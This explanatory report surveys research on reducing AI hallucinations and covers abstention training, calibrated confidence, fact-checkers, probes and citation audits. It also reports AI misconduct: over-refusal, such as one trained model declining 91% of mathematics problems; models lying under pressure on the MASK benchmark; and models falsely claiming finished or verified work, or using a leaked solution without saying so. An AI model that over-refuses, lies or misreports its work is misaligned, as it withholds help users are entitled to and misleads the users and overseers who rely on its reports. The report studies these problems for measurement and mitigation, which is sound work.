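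On SimpleQA, KnowRL reduced the wrong answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. Most of the change seems to come from the reward for refusing rather than the reasoning check. Wrong answers still fell to 60.7% without the check, but rose to 80.7% when the check was kept and the reward for the final answer was removed. When Ren, Qiao and colleagues changed the refusal reward to −1, the model became cautious at first and then returned to guessing, ending at 78.7% wrong. This is expected, because a guess with any chance of being correct then has a higher expected reward than refusing.

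Ren, Qiao and colleagues take the higher refusal rate as a sign that the model has learned the limits of its knowledge, but their figures only weakly support this. If a model abstains on the right questions, a larger share of the answers it still gives should be correct. TruthRL raised that share from 53% to 74% for Llama on CRAG. KnowRL made Skywork more reluctant to answer the Chinese questions, but no better at choosing which ones to answer. Over five samples, its wrong answers halved, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about one in ten (10.95% before and 10.30% after).

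A fixed penalty also commits the developer to one balance between errors and unanswered questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that to serve a customer for whom errors are more harmful, the developer generally has to retrain the model or choose another one.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining by question, for agents that search for their answers. Before training, the experimenters estimate how often the model gets each question right. Abstaining then earns 1 minus that estimate, adjusted for how bold the developer wants the model to be. Without the adjustment, abstaining earns 0.2 on a question the model gets right 80% of the time and 0.9 on one it gets right 10% of the time. The reward falls if the model starts to abstain too often during training and rises if it abstains too rarely.

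### Rewarding stated confidence

Rather than withholding a doubtful answer, a model can give it together with a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts.

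Suppose that a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table gives its reward for several levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model maximizes its reward for a given answer by stating its confidence accurately. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

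The reward never favours abstaining, because an abstention earns 0 and p² is greater than 0 for any answer that has a chance of being right. An application that should withhold doubtful answers therefore needs a separate rule, such as showing only answers with a stated confidence above 75%. The developer can change this threshold without retraining, but the threshold works only if the stated confidence is reliable.

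The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. The type of penalty also matters, because a logarithmic penalty can reward a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence more than an honest attempt. In a toy prediction task, the model learned to answer this way and its accuracy fell to zero. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

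The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, but the model's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 37 percentage points on average. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and reduced the gap to 3 points. The model trained with it still answered every question, but its outputs were longer, at 249 tokens (words or word fragments) against 92, because it also wrote out its reasons for doubt. Without that analysis, its outputs were 113 tokens long and the gap was 9 points.

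The improvement carried over only partly to six other test sets, where the average gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained on correctness alone. A 75% threshold would therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. For a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the gap on HotpotQA narrowed only from 36 points to 23.

A model can also score well on calibration by accident. The model trained on correctness alone reported 85–100% confidence in almost every answer, so it seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time. Testers need question sets of varied difficulty to distinguish constant confidence from real judgement.

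Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. On HotpotQA, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 31 points, only slightly smaller than for the model trained on correctness alone. A reward for abstaining only requires the model to learn whether its chance of being right is above a threshold, not what that chance is.

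### What happens inside the model

These methods change how often a model abstains but don't show how it decides to. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) examined how that decision is made inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used both answerable and unanswerable questions, including some whose answer was missing from the supplied text.

Before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible opening. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score for an opening that leads to an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other opening. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and these predictions matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases. The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. However,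 it was still positive for 27% of those questions.

To find the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or abstains, the experimenters attached a dial to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two kinds of processing unit in these models. They tuned all the dials together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing them first towards fully on and then towards fully off. The units whose dials resisted the push were the ones that mattered, and they made up a median of 5.2% of all units. Units that promoted answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers, and units that promoted abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstaining often comes too late and is too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

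Changing the units' strength gives causal support for this account. Amplifying the abstention units up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with a thousandfold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. Amplifying the answering units tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions.

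When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering units, the models answered more often, which doesn't fit a simple tug-of-war. They attribute this to the units also carrying much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

A small classifier that read only the identified units chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, about 12 percentage points better than the models' own first-word preference. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier that read the same number of other randomly chosen units was right only about 69% of the time, so accuracy depends on which units the classifier reads.

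This is good evidence that the identified units influence the decision in these models. It is much weaker evidence about the birthday type of error, where the question has an answer that the model never learned, because the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the classifier result on two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the leading commercial systems.

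### How training goes wrong

A model that seldom answers makes few errors, so over-refusal is easy to mistake for success. One older method, R-Tuning, samples 256 answers to each training question and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none is correct. Wei and colleagues used it to train Llama on CRAG questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model declined 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. With TruthRL, the model answered 84.6% of the same problems correctly, so training a model to abstain need not cause over-refusal.

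Testers can detect whether a model is withholding correct answers by asking for its best guess each time it abstains. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this with PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. A low error rate among the remaining answers would not have revealed how many correct answers it withheld.

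Graders make mistakes too, and the model learns from them. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with simple matching rules, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but correct answers fell to about zero because the model had learned to abstain on nearly everything. Such rules can reject a correct answer for being worded differently from the reference, which makes answering seem riskier than it is. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that exact matching had marked wrong and found that 40 were correct. They did not choose the responses to represent the whole test, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it is a good reason to read a sample of the grader's decisions before trusting the reward.

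Long answers are harder to reward because each may contain dozens of claims. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the standard checkers, which look up evidence for each claim, are too slow and expensive to use during reinforcement learning. Methods that work on short trivia questions therefore don't transfer directly to essays or reports.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler score, giving an answer 1 if the retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. This rule is clear but severe. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims would score 1 only about 36% of the time, and a cautious single sentence would score 1 far more often. To limit such side effects, the method also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

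*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage, using a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. A second model judges truthfulness without searching, which speeds up training but lets that model's mistakes affect the reward. Tests need to report the number of correct facts per answer alongside the error rate, or a model that writes less will seem more truthful.

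### Retraining or changing the prompt

Terven and colleagues did twelve reinforcement learning runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, which took 23.7 hours on a single chip, or about two hours each. Evaluating the trained models and the untrained one took another seven hours. The three variations they tested in the training method gave no consistent gains. A separate component that decides which answers to show did better, and each of its training runs took less than 40 minutes. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions each and the separate component 2,000, so these times are little help in estimating how long a leading developer needs to retrain a commercial model.

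A model can also be prompted to admit ignorance, which requires no training. I-CALM asks the model for its confidence, tells it to be truthful and responsible, and states that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those answers wrong, compared with 53% when it answered almost every question.

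A simpler method did slightly better for this model. When Zong and colleagues kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. I-CALM did better on the other two models they tested.

Changing the prompt can also repair damage from training. One of Damani and colleagues' models, trained on mathematics, began putting random numbers in its answers to other kinds of questions. Adding one instruction to the prompt raised its accuracy on those questions from 43.8% to 49.8%. But a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. Given the plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

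## Checking an answer before it reaches the reader

Some of a model's drafts will contain false claims, no matter how a developer trains or prompts it. A checker looks for these claims before the reader sees the answer. It can compare the draft with outside evidence or look for signs that the model was uncertain. Outside evidence takes longer to gather, but it can expose an error that the model makes every time.

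### From draft to checked answer

In the full procedure, the system retrieves documents and the model writes a draft from them. The system then splits the draft into claims, looks for support for each, and corrects, removes or flags those that lack it.

Retrieval usually works on short passages. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how software divides the source texts into passages and represents each one as a list of numbers, so that it can find those closest in meaning to the question. The model receives these passages along with the question, which lets it use recent or specialised material but doesn't ensure that its draft stays within that material. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported information or contradict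 the documents, even when the documents are relevant.

A checker needs to split the draft into separate facts because one sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes" contains two correct facts about her birth and a wrong number of prizes. A text's FActScore is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia to score biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

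The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) replaced the fixed source with Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that SAFE uses only the short snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

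Their own checker opens the full web page or PDF and selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. After each round of searching, a language model checks whether there is enough evidence, for at most five rounds. The checker then gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

Other recent systems prepare for the check while they write. *ScientistOne* (2026), which automates research, tags each claim with its evidence. The checker compares numbers with the experimental log, allowing for differences such as percentages written as fractions, and drops any claim tagged as unsourced. For citations, it has a language model judge whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. This is quick, but an abstract seldom contains the details that a specific claim depends on.

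A report may cite a source once and draw on it for several paragraphs, so a checker that reads only sentences with citations will skip much of the text. *DEER* (2025) traces each uncited claim to the earlier sentence that cites its source.

The last step is difficult because an unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that had been labelled unsupported. For 43% of them, one Wikipedia sentence was enough to contradict the claim. Another 23% were mostly claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true, and 10% were annotators' mistakes. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, therefore requires separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and does not treat a failure to open a source as a contradiction.

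A checker can correct a claim when the evidence gives the right answer, as with Curie's two prizes. When it finds no evidence either way, it can flag the claim, which keeps information that deletion would lose. Deletion can also damage the surrounding text. If a checker removes the claim that a woman founded a company, a later sentence about how the company grew under its founder may no longer make sense.

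### A worked example with 20 claims

If every answer contains 20 claims and each claim is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of answers contain at least one error. With a checker that removes 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, the chance that any one claim is false and stays in the answer is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the share of answers with an error falls to 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%.

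The checker also removes 20 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.98 true claims from the average answer, but only 0.32 false ones, because few of the claims are false. About three out of four deletions therefore remove true claims, which is a good reason to flag doubtful claims or recheck them before deleting them.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they often occur in clusters, as when a model confuses two people with the same name. If the same number of false claims came in groups of four, only 10% of answers would contain an error before checking. But the checker would have to catch all four false claims to remove every error from an answer, which it would do only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). About 6% of answers would still contain an error, so checking would reduce the share of faulty answers by less than half, instead of by about three quarters.

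The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that half of the false claims come from misconceptions that the checker shares and always accepts, while it still catches 80% of the rest. About 21% of answers would then contain an error after checking. A second independent pass would reduce the original 8% to under 2%, but if both passes shared the same misconceptions, the second would only reduce 21% to 19%.

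Checking an answer helps when the evidence doesn't come from the same source as the error. A model that checks its own draft from memory can repeat its original mistake. Two different models can also share a misconception if they learned from similar text or rely on the same mistaken web page.

### Signals that need no outside source

Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning rather than wording. The method samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In the simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

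−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. If they split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. A developer can set a threshold above which the system withholds the answer or checks it with a search.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as the three dates a chatbot gave for Kalai's birthday.

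A probe checks an answer using the model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to estimate from these numbers whether a name, date or citation was made up. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Each name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens.

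Obeso and colleagues trained the probes on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, had labelled each item as supported or not. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the simple probe scored a made-up item higher than a real one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained together with small additions to the model did so 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, which they adapted for long answers, did so 71% of the time, about the same as simpler measures of the model's uncertainty about its next word.

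The better probe caught 72% of unsupported items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. At those rates, in an answer with 20 names and dates, one of them invented, it would flag 1.9 real items on average and miss the invented one more than a quarter of the time. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to stop Llama from giving doubtful answers to short questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They judge the method not reliable enough for commercial use.

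These probes also focus on made-up items, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real book credited to a real author who didn't write it. Probes for lying instead target conflicts between what a model asserts and the information it has.

Semantic entropy and probes both have trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. If the training text often repeats a wrong date, the model may give that date ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy of its answers will be zero. A probe can use only the information in the model's activations, and these may be no different for a falsehood than for a fact if the model has learned both equally thoroughly and has learned nothing that contradicts the falsehood.

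A result from Obeso and colleagues is consistent with this limit. They used probes attached to one model to check text written by another, and detection worked less well on text from larger models. They suggest that a larger model's text may include correct facts that the checking model hasn't learned, which the probe can't distinguish from invented ones.

### What happens when models can search

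Fan and colleagues tested how well models support their claims in conversation, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. For each of the three subjects other than programming, they used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per subject.

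The table gives the hallucination rates in percent. For programming, the rate is the share of responses containing any made-up package, function or installation command. For the other subjects, it is the share of checked claims whose source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search |
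|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search greatly reduced hallucination rates for research papers and medical guidelines, but slightly raised GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's on programming. Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these rates may no longer apply. The rates also measure whether the cited source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, so a correct statement counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't support it. Claims without a citation are left out.

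Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented unsupported claims. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found.

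One example cites a real paper for the claim that the SimpleQA test includes time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss this error.

Results look much better on easier questions. In OpenAI's tests of five of its reasoning models with web browsing, hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7% on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, which mostly concern well-documented subjects. HalluHard answers must provide obscure details, and the cited source itself must support them, which is closer to what a lawyer or researcher needs.

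An error in one response can also affect the next. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first response reappeared later in the conversation. It therefore helps to check each response before the model uses it as context for the next one.

### Whether citations exist and support the text

Invented references were common in early chatbots. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined 636 citations in 84 short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the study found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

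Made-up references now appear in published research. The same 2026 paper cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, in which the share containing made-up references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports another audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Anyone can look up a reference, so these cases show that people often skip a simple check, even in work that has editors and reviewers.

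A poor checker can also make fabricated references seem more common than they are. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. The new version corrected how the software extracted and classified references, and put the rate at about 0.14%. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references will produce about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

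Some false alarms come from web links that worked when the page was written but later stopped working. Checkers consult the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish these dead links from invented ones. Looking up a paper only by its DOI, the code that identifies it, can also cause false alarms, because the title and authors may identify a real paper even when the DOI is wrong. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models consistently got the DOI wrong more often than any other part of a reference.

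Checking that a source supports a sentence takes more work. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price of $35 billion for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, but cited a page that had never existed. A checker should correct the date in the first report and replace the citation in the second.

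### How well automatic checkers agree with people

To test their checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. This took the students about ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often three automatic checkers agreed with their joint verdicts.

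| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The automatic checkers matched people closely on whether a source exists, but less closely on whether it supports a claim. Fan and colleagues' checker did best on support, but it beat the OpenAI model by only about four claims. The HalluHard rates come from this checker, so they include its errors.

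An agreement rate combines false claims that the checker missed with true ones that it flagged. Obeso and colleagues measured the two separately for the system that labelled their training data. They inserted 904 errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages, and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search found 80.6% of them. It also flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. At these rates, about 8% of answers in the 20-claim example would still contain an error, but the checker would remove about three true claims per answer instead of one.

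The choice of checking model can matter as much as the procedure. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, gave five models a list of known errors about his own life and asked them to find those errors in AI-written biographies. GPT-4o mini found 34% of them, and about three quarters of the passages it flagged were not errors. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, with almost no false alarms. The test covers only one person's biography, and it was easier than ordinary checking because the models already had the list of errors.

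People also make mistakes when checking answers, particularly on technical subjects. In a trial for *DeepFact* (2026), researchers tried to verify AI-written research reports. A report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a single difficult one could take hours to check. Annotators with doctoral-level training worked more slowly and made more errors when the report was outside their specialty, even within research on language models.

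### Where a check can be complete

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. A person or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how confident it was.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the reader thinks it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem about subtraction may differ from the one a reader has in mind. Someone also has to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. A person may need to read only the statement and its definitions, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines.

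In software, some narrower claims can be checked completely. When a model recommends a package, looking up the name in the official registry shows whether a package of that name exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned in about 40,000 responses each. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest from 2024. A lookup would catch a name that nobody has registered, but it would miss one that an attacker has registered for a package containing malicious code.

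Most questions have no equivalent of the kernel. FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but poorly for a question about whether a patient should take a particular drug, since guidelines may differ and one wrong dose matters more than ten correct background facts.

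For health claims, *When fluency outpaces provenance* also covers whether a source suits the user's situation, which depends on the study's design, date and participants. A claim about treatment can match its citation exactly and still mislead an older patient if the study included only young adults. When experts disagree, a checker can report which sources support each position, but it can't settle the dispute by counting sources.

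### Delay and cost

A company may know how to check an answer and still decide not to. Chatbots usually display text as the model writes it, but a claim-by-claim checker has to wait for at least a complete sentence and then search. SAFE runs five searches per claim, so an answer with 20 claims takes 100. The company can hold the answer back until the check is finished, or show it immediately and add corrections later, when the reader may already have acted on the original answer.

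In Fan and colleagues' test, the search fees for checking ten responses came to about $0.11, or roughly one cent each. The rest of the cost came from the language model that read the evidence. One cent is negligible for a legal memo, but at that rate a service that produces a billion answers a day would pay about $11 million a day in search fees alone. Human checking is far more expensive, at about $4 for each short biography in Min and colleagues' study.

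Semantic entropy avoids the search fees but requires the model to write several answers instead of one. Probes cost almost nothing extra because they use numbers the model already computes. A developer could therefore run a probe on every answer and search only for the items it flags. In the earlier example of 20 names and dates, one of them invented, Obeso and colleagues' better probe would flag fewer than three items for checking instead of all 20. But it would miss 28% of inventions, which would then never reach the search-based checker.

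## Testing whether a model misleads its users

A fact-check checks only whether a statement is true, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. If a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed when two fail, it may have misread the results or never run the tests, and the report is false either way. A fact-check can also miss a dishonest report that happens to be true.

To find deception, a tester also has to establish what the model had reason to believe. The tester can ask the model when it has no incentive to lie, set a task where the tester controls what the model can know, or examine the model's reasoning and internal activity.

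### Comparing statements with beliefs

MASK, the honesty benchmark introduced by Ren and colleagues, determines what a model believes by questioning it. Each of the benchmark's roughly 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The tester asks about the proposition neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief on the matter, so its statement can't be scored as a lie.

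The tester also gives the model a pressure prompt describing a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. A second language model reads every response and records which answer, if any, the response commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, but "some people say" does not. A program then compares the tested model's answer to the pressure prompt with its belief. The table applies this to the poverty example.

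| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Fact-check | MASK verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | True | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | False | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | False | Honest mistake |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | True | Lie |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Nothing to check | Evasive, not a lie |
| Answers conflict | Not above 5% | False | No belief, not a lie |

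*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK. They include requests to invent statistics, produce disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Some prompts test whether the model stands by a falsehood it has already told. Others privately give the model specific facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Prompts of this last kind need no neutral questions because the tester already knows what information the model has.

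A model's MASK score is the share of examples in which it doesn't lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. TruthfulQA similarly counts "No comment" as perfectly truthful. A high MASK score therefore doesn't mean that a model usually tells the truth under pressure. In early 2025, lie rates among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, but none of the models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

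The automatic verdicts are also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. As another check, they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer was honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had lied or been openly honest. This is fairly good evidence that MASK detects something the model can identify as lying.

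Some of these cases are arguably not lies to the user. Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that the output could plausibly deceive somebody, but they don't check separately for an intent to mislead. A user who asks for a false press statement knows it is false, and its readers are the people who might be deceived. MASK therefore measures both whether a model lies to its user and whether it will help the user lie to others. It doesn't measure deception by omission, where every sentence is true but the model leaves out something important.

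### A newer model that lies more readily

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a fall in honesty on MASK. Mythos 5.1 avoided contradicting its own beliefs on about 85% of 904 public prompts, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. It contradicted its beliefs about three times as often as Opus 5. The sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic released the model with this regression.

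The change came about because Mythos 5.1 followed the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts, more readily. When those instructions called for it, the model asserted that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It noted in its written reasoning that the claims were false, but treated the requests as low-harm.

Some requests for false statements are harmless. A novelist may want lines for a conspiracy theorist, and a model that refused to write them would be a poor assistant. But chatbot users usually can't see the system prompt, so they may not know that a company told the model to make a false claim. If a model lies whenever it expects little harm, its honesty depends on how well it predicts harm, often without knowing who will read the answer or what they will do with it.

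Another test in the same system card, by contrast, showed improvement. Anthropic had AI investigators put each model through about 4,100 simulated investigations, then scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to misrepresent the contents of files or earlier messages.

The two results are compatible because the tests create different incentives. MASK prompts often include an instruction to lie, whereas the audit mainly tests for deception that nobody requested. The audit is therefore more informative for a company that wants to know whether its coding assistant reports its work accurately, while a company that lets customers write their own system prompts has more reason to look at MASK.

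Outside testers can repeat the MASK result using Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, but they must request access to the questions. Anthropic used the public questions, so a future improvement could be partly due to those questions appearing in training data. Ren and colleagues keep 500 examples private to detect this.

### False reports about the model's own work

When a question concerns the model's own work, the tester can often rely on a record of what happened. OpenAI did this in two deception tests for GPT-6 Astra. One gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. Because the tester disabled the tool, they can grade the message without knowing what the model believes.

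At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. The other test checks coding tasks for false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, verified its work or was still working in the background. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the developer instructions that its own products use to discourage it. The rates therefore don't show how often users encounter these false reports. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%, which would call for very different precautions. The comparison is still useful because both models were tested under the same conditions. OpenAI built several of its other alignment tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on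 them, but OpenAI doesn't say this about the two deception tests.

Anthropic's models have also improved on a similar measure. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Fable 5's June system card.

These tests may miss a model that doesn't say where its work came from. Anthropic tests for this by giving a model a coding problem and leaving the solution somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same package. Using the solution is not necessarily wrong, but a user who isn't told may think the model worked out the fix and overestimate what it can do elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This rate was lower than Opus 5's and higher than Mythos 5's, although the sample was too small to establish that Mythos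 5.1 was worse than Mythos 5.

### Training a model to confess

GPT-4o's admissions that it lied on MASK suggest that asking a model for a separate report on what it did could help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that states whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts.

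A model can sometimes earn a high score from an ordinary grader by making poor work look good. If admitting this lowered the score, training would teach the model to hide it. OpenAI therefore rewards the model's confession, a report on its own compliance, only for honesty and doesn't reduce the answer's reward when the model admits a violation. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 trained on ordinary tasks most of the time. In 25% of cases, it did the task and then wrote a confession, and the training applied to the confession instead of the task.

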